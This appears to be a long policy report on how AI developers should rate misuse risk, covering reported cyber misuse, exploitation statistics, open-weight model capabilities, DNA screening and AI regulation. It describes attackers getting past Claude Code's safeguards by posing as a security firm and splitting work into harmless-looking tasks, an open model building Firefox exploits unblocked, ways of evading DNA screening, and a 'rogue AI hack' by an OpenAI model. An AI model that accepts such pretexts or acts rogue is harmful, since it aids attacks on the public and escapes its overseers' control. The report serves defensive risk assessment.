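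Even an imperfect profile would improve on most current policies. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic, a coding company, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Anthropic described several kinds of people who might seek chemical or biological weapons, but no cyber attackers. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no threat actors of either kind. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had largely published nothing on the subject.

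### Reported misuse

The best-known case involves a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The attackers pretended to be a security firm doing legitimate tests and split the work into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six points in each attack. Claude sometimes invented login details, so the attackers had to check its results.

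The campaign Anthropic described is strong evidence of intent and successful misuse. It also shows that a skilled group found a closed model worth using despite its safeguards. It does not show how many of the break-ins would have failed without AI. Anthropic could describe the campaign in such detail only because the attackers used its service. If they had run a downloaded model, investigators would have had to work out the AI's role from whatever the attackers left behind.

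OpenAI's October 2025 report was less dramatic. Since February 2024, the company had disrupted more than 40 networks that misused its models. It found that these networks mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods and gained no new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. Both companies could observe only their own customers and had an interest in showing that their monitoring works.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes one of its examples, a flaw in business software that an AI research agent found on its own. Within four days after the flaw was announced, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and five more followed within the week. The researchers suggest, only as a possibility, that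 attackers are using AI to work out from a published fix how to attack systems that don't have it yet.

Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used AI to plan attacks and gain tactical advantages, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The group's intent was already clear, so the new information is about its means. The militants mostly used closed models, which suggests that even determined users don't all switch to open models when good ones are available. It is unknown how much extra harm the group did with AI.

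### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. Many people expected a wave of break-ins.

Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, a PHP bug, rose quickly. By October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Dozens of experts said the same a day later (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). The security firm Sophos had reported a successful attempt but then retracted the report.

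Confirmed successes followed, first on decoys, which are computers that researchers deliberately leave vulnerable to attract attackers. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, one researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on his decoys by October 26. Decoys and sensors run by a laboratory in Delft had received more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, but nobody had reported a mass attack.

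Three days later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, described a campaign by a suspected Chinese group that had broken into 24 firewalls, the devices that protect a network's edge. The group started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed it to 240, and concentrated on two servers that appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Most of these attacks took place on October 23 and 24, so the campaign was under way while experts were saying that no attempt had succeeded.

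The experts had little chance of noticing it, because the attackers used private code written for one product and a short list of victims. The account comes from a single company, Dream, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA declined to comment on it, but an outside expert thought the campaign matched a known Chinese group. Dream also found traces of Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi, which show that the group had access to closed and open models, but not how much either contributed.

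Irei (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that specialists still disagree about whether the alarm was justified. The lack of a mass attack is good evidence that the flaws were hard to exploit on many different systems at once. It is weaker evidence that attackers lacked the will or the skill, because some possible victims, including Japanese banks, had gone offline and others had rushed to install the fixes. A developer that lowered its cyber rating because October passed without a mass attack may be mistaking the effect of these defences for restraint by attackers.

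### A constant share of a doubled total

The number of disclosed software flaws more than doubled in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by November 13. Another tracker had counted 48,150 in all of 2025. According to VulnCheck, the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

The number of flaws that attackers use can rise even when the share stays stable. If the share had been 1.4% in both years, the number would have more than doubled, from 674 of 48,150 flaws to 1,403 of 100,222. The number matters more to defenders than the share, because a hospital is no safer when attackers ignore another 50,000 flaws.

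The share differed between the two years. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) lists 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025, or about 1.8% of that year's disclosures. An increase from 884 to 1,403 would be 59%, which is large but well short of a doubling.

Even the 1,403 was calculated, not counted. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first six months. To reach 1,403 by mid-November, the monthly rate would have had to rise to almost two and a half times its first-half level. If the 1.4% is the mid-year figure carried forward, the true total is probably lower.

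Other counts also show exploitation growing more slowly than disclosure. Researchers at Cisco Talos found that disclosures rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). The security firm Rapid7 counted twice as many serious flaws in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, but the number of newly exploited ones held roughly steady at 40. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. These organisations use different sources and standards of proof, so a developer should follow one series over time rather than compare figures across organisations.

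The share of disclosed flaws known to have been exploited is a poor indicator. The tracking site Zero Day Clock does not calculate it, partly because more organisations may now register flaws, which raises the number of disclosures even if nobody finds more. Evidence of exploitation also arrives late. New flaws enter the total as soon as they are disclosed, but attacks on them may come to light months or years later, so the share looks too low at first when disclosures surge.

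Garrity also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. AI therefore seems to have increased the number of known flaws without making each one more likely to be exploited. None of these figures measures harm directly, because attackers may use one flaw against a single victim and another against thousands.

### Why counts mislead

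Better detection can raise the number of reported cases even when misuse is falling. Suppose that 500 people try to misuse a model in one year and the developer detects 20% of them, so it reports 100 cases. The next year only 400 people try, but a new monitoring system detects 40% of them, so the developer reports 160 cases. Reported misuse has risen by 60% while actual misuse has fallen by 20%. The developer could correct for this by running the new system on a sample of the previous year's records, if it has kept them.

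Attack counts also depend on where people look. In November 2026 VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records system, after helping to publish a large batch of flaws in it. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks came within a day and that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 in 23 days. VulnCheck would have seen none of them without the decoys. The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, so counting attacks gives a very different impression from counting attackers.

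None of the OpenEMR flaws was in CISA's catalogue, even though attackers were using eight of them against the decoys. Garrity found a similar gap in the first half of the year, when CISA listed only 12 of the 61 flaws that attackers had exploited against VulnCheck's decoys. A developer that relied on the catalogue alone would have missed about four-fifths of them.

Skilled attackers make the problem worse because they try not to be noticed. They can spread their work over many accounts, make each request harmless on its own or use a private copy of an open model. A developer's records will therefore underrepresent experts relative to clumsy beginners. In the invented two-profile example, the three expert groups caused five-sixths of the expected harm, but a monitoring system could easily miss all three.

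### When misusers move to other models

A developer may detect fewer misusers only because some have moved to another model. Suppose 200 people misuse a closed model and its developer detects 30% of them, or 60. A rival then releases an equally useful open-weight model. Of the 200 misusers, 120 switch to the open model, and another 100 people start misusing it. The developer still detects 30% of the 80 who stayed, or 24. Its count has fallen by 60%, while the total number of misusers has risen from 200 to 300.

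| | Before the open model | After the open model |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers of the closed model | 200 | 80 |
| Misusers of the open model | 0 | 100 + 120 = 220 |
| Cases the developer notices | 60 | 24 |
| All misusers | 200 | 300 |

The developer's safeguards could also have produced the same fall by discouraging people, and the developer can't tell from its own records whether people gave up or moved to open models. The other signals can help it tell. If people gave up, interest and harm should fall too. If they moved, investigators should find more traces of open models after attacks, while the number of attacks holds steady or rises. The developer should not lower the rating for absolute risk until it has checked these signals.

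### How much a quiet year should lower an estimate

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that a skilled group is using its model for serious attacks, then monitors for a year and finds nothing. How far it should lower its estimate depends on how likely the monitoring was to detect such a group.

We first assume that the developer had a 10% chance of noticing an active group and that its monitoring never raises a false alarm. At a starting estimate of 40%, a group would be active in 40 out of 100 such years. The developer would notice it in four of them and miss it in 36. The 60 years without an active group would also be quiet, so a group would be active in 36 of the 96 quiet years. A quiet year should therefore lower the estimate only from 40% to 37.5%.

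The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If *p* is the estimate before the year began and *d* is the chance of noticing an active group:

*estimate after a quiet year = p × (1 − d) ÷ (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)*

| Chance of noticing an active group | Estimate before | Estimate after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 40% | 25% |
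| 90% | 40% | About 6% |

Further years without a detection lower the estimate only slowly. If a group active throughout had an independent 10% chance of being noticed each year, five years without a detection would still leave the estimate at about 28%. The true figure should be higher, because a group that knows how to avoid the monitoring in the first year will probably avoid it in the fifth.

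The developer therefore needs to estimate *d*. It can hire testers to pose as misusers, without telling the monitoring staff, and see how many the staff catch. If they catch three out of 30, the chance of noticing misuse is probably low. It may be lower still for expert misusers, who have more time and a stronger reason to hide than the testers do. But a single confirmed case shows that someone is misusing the model, however poor the monitoring. A rating should therefore usually rise faster after a confirmed case than it falls after a quiet period.

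### Whether open models are behind the rise in attacks

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread to people who would not use them safely. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be an "actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects these warnings and compares them with Lambert's earlier view. He had argued that the open-weight GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, that little had changed in the month or more since its release, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open from the start.

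Lambert largely stood by this at the end of October, but was nervous. He conceded that "fine" understates the expense and hard work ahead, and expected open models to accelerate existing trends without a sudden jump in risk. His best argument is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit it.

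A month without obvious harm is weak support for Lambert's earlier view, for the same reason that a quiet year is. Garrity found a median of 80 days between the publication of a flaw and the first evidence of exploitation, and attacks with a new model may take as long to come to light. He concluded that the effect of AI on attacks had been "real but modest", but his data ended in June, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

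The evidence for blaming open models is also incomplete. Most counts of exploited flaws have risen, but none of them separates attacks that used open models from those that used closed models or no AI at all. The most detailed public case, Anthropic's, involved a closed model, as did most of Boko Haram's reported AI use. The group that attacked the firewalls had both open and closed models. Closed models may account for most of the public record simply because their developers can observe and report misuse.

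The evidence supports a moderate increase in the estimated likelihood of cyberattacks, whichever models are responsible. To estimate its own marginal risk, a developer would also need a precise figure for how much open models contribute, which the evidence does not provide. Investigators could make this easier to estimate by recording in every case whether they looked for AI tools and which ones they found.

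## When society's defences may lower a rating

During the PHP alarm of October 2026, organisations that went offline or quickly installed the fixes may have prevented a wave of break-ins. A developer doesn't control such societal defences, but if they make attacks less likely to succeed or less damaging, they reduce the expected harm from the same model. The rating for absolute risk should then fall. In the invented example of 500 criminal groups, faster patching halved the yearly harm without any change to the model. A developer has to find out how much a defence hinders the particular people it is worried about, which is often much less than one would expect from the headline figures.

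### Adaptation, and how Microsoft counts it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of reducing harm from AI. Developers and governments can limit which abilities exist and who can use them, or society can adapt to reduce the harm expected from a given ability once it has spread to a given extent. Climate policy similarly combines cutting emissions with preparing for the warming that still happens.

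"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Its example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails and steal an arms manufacturer's secrets. The company can keep its employees' contact details private to make the attempt harder (avoidance), train employees to recognise such emails (defence), and plant false documents among the real ones so that a theft does less damage (remedy). In the formula for expected harm, avoidance mainly reduces the number of attackers and attempts, defence mainly reduces the chance of success, and remedy mainly reduces the damage per success.

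Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean society's capacity to adapt, but a risk rating should count only adaptation that has already happened. A rich country may have the money and engineers to update every hospital's software, but the hospitals are no safer until someone installs the updates.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2026 lets society's defences influence a model's ratings before the company applies safeguards. Microsoft rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical, and the rating can reflect social and institutional factors as well as test results. Only a high or critical rating leads to further review and stronger protections before release, so credit for society's defences could decide whether a model gets those protections. The framework does not specify how much a defence may lower the rating or what evidence the company needs.

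It also barely covers what happens if a defence weakens. Microsoft repeats its detailed assessment when a released model's risk profile changes materially, but its examples are all changes to the model itself, such as further training. A developer that lowers a model's risk rating because of outside defences should also repeat the assessment if those defences fail.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

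Anthropic uses its models to look for security flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Its public ledger (Anthropic, 2026) gives these totals for November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
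| Fixed by them | 629 |

On May 22, maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to figures reproduced by Openwall (2026). The share later doubled to about 12%, but the number of flaws still waiting for a fix tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over that period, maintainers fixed about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 149. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

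The backlog may be less dangerous than its size suggests. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also found 202 fixes in the detailed entries when Anthropic's summary gave 421, so the fix rate is uncertain too.

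But other people can find the same flaws. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the published ones before Anthropic reported them, and an attacker with a capable open-weight model might find other flaws first. A fix also protects nobody until users install it, and the ledger does not measure installation.

### Attacks on Firefox before the update arrives

A published fix can even help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw is. Mozilla adds security fixes to the public code of its Firefox browser before it ships them to users, and the time between these two steps is called the patch gap. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Mozilla describes the fixes in the public code as ordinary improvements.

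*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could exploit the patch gap. The researchers gave the model a current version of Firefox, simple tools and the information public when that version came out. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. The researchers repeated the test on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026.

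The model succeeded against all six, using about $1,000 of computing for each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other company that hosted the model blocked the work, which Ament and colleagues had presented as a security exercise.

The $1,000 does not include preparation. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including early tests and a realistic offline copy of the browser's environment. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, although Ament and colleagues think that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27.

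Both browsers now ship updates every week. If a fix becomes public just after one update and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw, users are exposed for up to five days before the next update. A developer that judged patching by Garrity's median of 80 days until the first evidence of exploitation would greatly overestimate the protection it provides. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would shorten the gap without requiring users to do anything.

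### Who has to screen DNA orders

Laboratories can order DNA from specialised companies or make it themselves with a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that assembles DNA sequences. Screening compares the requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones, such as those from deadly viruses, and checks who the customer is. It can stop someone who has learned, perhaps with an AI model's help, how to make a biological weapon from getting the DNA they need.

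*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a policy the White House issued on November 5, 2026. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and new benchtop machines, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), and report suspicious orders. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

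The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both covered and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The rules take full effect in October 2027, and a later administration can revise them. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to all suppliers, and members of both parties have introduced bills on the subject.

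Experts quoted in China Science Daily (Wang, 2026) welcomed the policy but listed further gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks someone could get around the 50-nucleotide limit by splitting an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules exclude benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without ordering it. The policy also applies only in the United States. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers.

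Developers do not yet have an official pass rate to use. Until now the US has relied largely on suppliers' own statements that they comply. NIST is to replace these with tests in which people pose as attackers, but the government has not guaranteed the funding. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* warns that motivated people can use biological AI tools to evade screening, so tests that use only known sequences would overstate the protection. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, which wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

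### Why 80% coverage can mean 18% less harm

In an invented example, ten equally large suppliers sell DNA. Eight screen their orders and catch 90% of the dangerous ones. One hundred people each place one dangerous order. Without screening, the suppliers would fill all 100.

If the 100 people choose suppliers at random, 80 orders go to companies that screen, and those companies fill eight of the orders. The other two companies fill all 20 of theirs. In total, 28 orders are filled, so screening cuts the harm by 72%. But some people will find out which companies don't screen and order from them.

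| How people choose a supplier | Dangerous orders filled | Fall in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| All choose at random | 28 | 72% |
| Half know who doesn't screen | 64 | 36% |
| Half know, and are three times as likely to cause harm | 64 | 18% |
| All know | 100 | 0% |

The third row is probably the most realistic of the four, because people skilled enough to use the DNA are also more likely to look for a lax supplier.

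Even these figures are too favourable if people can try again, because a buyer refused by one company can order from others and will eventually find one that doesn't screen. Reporting suspicious orders to the police therefore matters as much as refusing them.

If all ten companies screened, the harm would fall by 90% in every row. In the second row, the first eight companies account for 36 percentage points of that reduction and the last two for 54. A developer should therefore be careful with claims such as "80% of the market screens its orders", because most of the protection may come from the remaining 20%.

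Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax. That secrecy would move the result towards the first row, but it limits what testers can publish. They could publish an overall pass rate for developers to use and share the names of the companies that failed only with the authorities.

### The lag as time to prepare

AISI describes the lag of four to seven months in hacking as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. The lag delays the harm an open-weight model will eventually do, but it lowers the later risk only if defenders use the time. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. On November 2, about 88% of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers knew about still had no fix. Two days later, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos Preview's successor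 in AISI's tests. Many of the reports were recent, so the unfixed flaws do not show that maintainers wasted seven months, but a developer that assumed in April that they would finish by November would have been wrong.

Laws and institutions often need longer than that. The American screening policy takes 340 days to phase in. Nobody has published a figure for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology, but if the lag were as short as in hacking, open-weight models would match the closed models of November 2026 between March and June 2027, months before the policy takes full effect. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) therefore recommends that developers publish the weights of advanced models only when they have credible evidence that the risks are manageable, and that governments invest in preparedness now.

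### Conditions for giving credit

A developer should lower a rating because of a societal defence only if the defence is already operating, covers the threat in question, has passed a realistic test and would still work if the developer's own safeguards failed. Neither patching nor DNA screening fully meets these conditions. If a defence later weakens, the developer should reverse the reduction.

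| Condition | Software patching | DNA screening in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Operates now | Yes, but with a growing backlog | Partly, until October 2027 |
| Covers the threat | Only known flaws, on systems whose owners install the fix | Only some buyers, and not every route to a pathogen |
| Has passed a realistic test | Chrome did, Firefox did not | NIST has yet to run its tests |
| Works when the model's safeguards fail | Uncertain, because the model may find new flaws | Uncertain, because AI tools may help people evade it |
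| Lasts | Until attackers get a better model | Until a government changes the policy or NIST runs out of money |

The fourth condition, that the defence works independently of the developer's safeguards, is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a developer's filters stop 90 of 100 people who want help with a biological weapon, and screening would stop half of those 100. If the two protections were independent, five of the ten who got past the filters would also get past screening. But those ten are probably more skilled than the rest. If screening stops only one of them, nine remain, almost twice as many as the developer expected. The failure of the filters could also cause the screening to fail, because the model might then help people evade it.

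A defence can also work well while close to its limit. Lambert took October reports of strained cyber emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. That may be true, but a fully occupied team cannot respond to a second wave of attacks. The developer should therefore check how much spare capacity a defence has as well as how it performed last month.

A defence can still lower a rating. Chrome's resistance is a reason to assume that the attack Ament and colleagues tested is less likely to succeed, but this doesn't extend to attacks on hospital networks. The register should record how far the defence lowered the rating, the evidence, and a date on which the reduction ends unless someone renews it. For software, that date should be no later than the next major open-weight release.

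### AI on the defenders' side

AI is strengthening many of these defences. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, and expects this to change the economics of hacking. *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* (The Next Web) explains that an attacker could always spend months looking for a single flaw, while the defender had to find them all. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, the attacker loses most of this advantage. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

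Firefox's later history supports a more cautious view. GLM-5.3 compromised six versions released at least about five months after those fixes. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more previously unknown flaws (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Mozilla may still be right in the long run, since a browser has a finite number of flaws, but programmers add new ones and nobody knows how many are left.

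Large companies are also fixing flaws faster. Anthropic reported in May that a release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. Small firms and volunteer projects may not keep up, and attackers can target them instead, just as they can switch to a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders.

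In the formula for expected harm, defenders' use of AI mostly lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. If AI lets attackers make twice as many attempts but lets defenders halve the chance that each succeeds, the expected harm stays the same. A developer that estimates this chance from recent attacks has already included the effect of defenders' AI and must not subtract it again, just as banks could not count the same control twice.

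AI can also make society easier to attack. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that operators of critical infrastructure in the US are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. For example, a power company may be better protected if it uses AI to find security flaws, but more exposed if it also uses AI to run its grid.

### Who pays for the protection

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and should become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that aligning models and restricting access to them will be enough. The spread of open-weight models supports their doubt, because a developer's safeguards cannot stop the misuse of anyone else's model.

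The objection is that a developer may take credit for protection that other people pay for. Suppose that misuse of its model causes $200 million of harm a year, and that hospitals and companies halve the harm by spending $40 million on better security. The developer then lowers its rating and relaxes its filters, which saves it $10 million but brings the harm back to $200 million. The public is no safer than before, the hospitals and companies have spent $40 million, and only the developer has gained.

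This is an objection to relaxing the filters, not to lowering the rating. A rating for absolute risk should reflect the actual danger, regardless of who reduced it, and a developer that ignored real improvements would misdirect its own efforts. But a lower rating does not entitle the developer to use up the safety that others have provided. The people providing it may also be unable to sustain their efforts. According to Wang, Esvelt expects the screening policy to create a great deal of work for institutions' biosafety officers, and many open-source projects depend on volunteers.

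Developers can pay for some of the protection. Google DeepMind has built a prototype, SynthID Bio, that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins so that DNA suppliers can recognise where they came from. NTI describes it as a proof of concept, so it does not justify a lower rating yet. People could also avoid it by using a design tool that adds no mark. For software, the most useful contribution may be paying people to check and fix flaws, since Anthropic says that human review limits how quickly it can report the flaws its models find.

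## Regulatory change: compliance risk and safety risk

The American DNA screening policy should make it harder to turn an AI model's advice into a biological weapon, but it places no duties on AI developers. Once screening works, a developer could therefore lower its risk rating for biological misuse, but its legal exposure would stay the same. Other legal changes, such as doubling California's fine for a late report, would increase developers' legal exposure but make the public no safer unless developers also changed how they work.

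Compliance risk is the expected cost to a company of breaking the law or being accused of breaking it, including fines, bans, lawsuits and legal fees. Safety risk is the expected harm to other people. A legal change can affect only one of these risks, or it can affect both, in the same direction or in opposite directions.

| | Compliance risk rises | Compliance risk falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety risk falls** | A law requires outside tests before release and fines developers that skip them, and the tests lead developers to fix flaws | A law protects developers from lawsuits when they warn software firms about flaws, so they send more warnings |
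| **Safety risk rises** | A law makes developers liable for whatever outside testers do with their models, so they stop admitting testers | A legislature repeals a duty to watch for misuse, and some developers stop watching |

In all four cases, the effect on safety depends on how people respond. A developer can change its compliance rating on the day a law takes effect, but should change its safety rating only when it has evidence that developers, attackers or defenders are behaving differently.

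### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. They must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers removed some safety and liability provisions before passing the bill.

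Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack by an OpenAI model in the summer of 2026. In August, the state still opened a formal investigation into the breach of Hugging Face (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and in November it sued OpenAI. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A developer that had checked only whether SB 53 covered the hack would have underestimated its compliance risk.

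New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

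The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

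In the US, Congress may override the state laws. A Republican and a Democrat published a draft bill in June that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. Restrepo thinks it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI (*The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026).

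Anthropic has drafted its own version of the FRONTIER Act, which leaked in October. It would also override a good deal of state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no law.

Bills that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse, and Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but sees a chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight. A developer should therefore not lower its compliance risk rating yet in the hope that Congress will override SB 53.

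China's economic planning agency said on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. The plan is not yet binding. It could eventually have a large effect on the safety ratings of American developers, even those with no business in China, because the best open-weight models are Chinese, and standards that covered the release of weights could change what attackers everywhere can download.

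| Law or plan | Compliance rating | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Higher since January 2026 | Lower only if the published frameworks and incident reports lead to better safeguards |
| RAISE Act | Higher from January 2027 | The same condition as for SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | Higher, especially for companies with large revenues | Lower if developers add safeguards or the Commission restricts dangerous models |
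| June draft in the US House | Lower for state laws, higher for audits | Depends on whether the audits would achieve more than the state laws |
| China's plan | No change yet | No change yet, but possibly lower if standards cover open-weight releases |

The same failure could bring very different fines in California and the EU, although it would endanger people equally in both places. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum fine for a violation under California's SB 53, about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine rises with revenue and would be about $2 billion after four such quarters, 2,000 times California's.

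### Separate documents for the law and for safety

When OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to address its legal duties, it called the older *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to severe risks and said that the older framework includes practices beyond what the law requires.

The legal document is still broader in some ways. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack on hospitals that killed 200 people would meet only the legal definition. The legal document also covers the manipulation of public opinion. But it applies only in some cases to models that OpenAI uses solely internally and, unlike the *Preparedness Framework*, it depends on legal thresholds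 for the computing power used in training.

OpenAI also separates the two kinds of risk when handling incidents. Staff first assess and contain an incident under a response plan whose definitions are broader than the law's, then check whether the law requires a report. This order is sensible because an incident can be dangerous without meeting the legal definition, as the gap in SB 53 showed. Updates to the legal document follow a different process from safety decisions. Safety staff can propose updates, but the legal department oversees the process and decides which are necessary.

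Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, called it a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Even if Calvin is right, Anthropic could be complying with the law, because SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it manages the risks of internal use but does not set a limit on those risks.

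SB 53 gives companies a reason to put modest promises in their legal framework and ambitious ones in a separate voluntary policy, where falling short is less likely to break the law. Suppose a developer promises in its legal framework to stop 95% of harmful requests in a monthly test, and one month it stops only 93%. It has broken its promise and could be fined. A rival that promised "appropriate safeguards" and stopped 80% would be hard to fine. If companies split their promises this way, outsiders have less power to enforce the ones that matter most.

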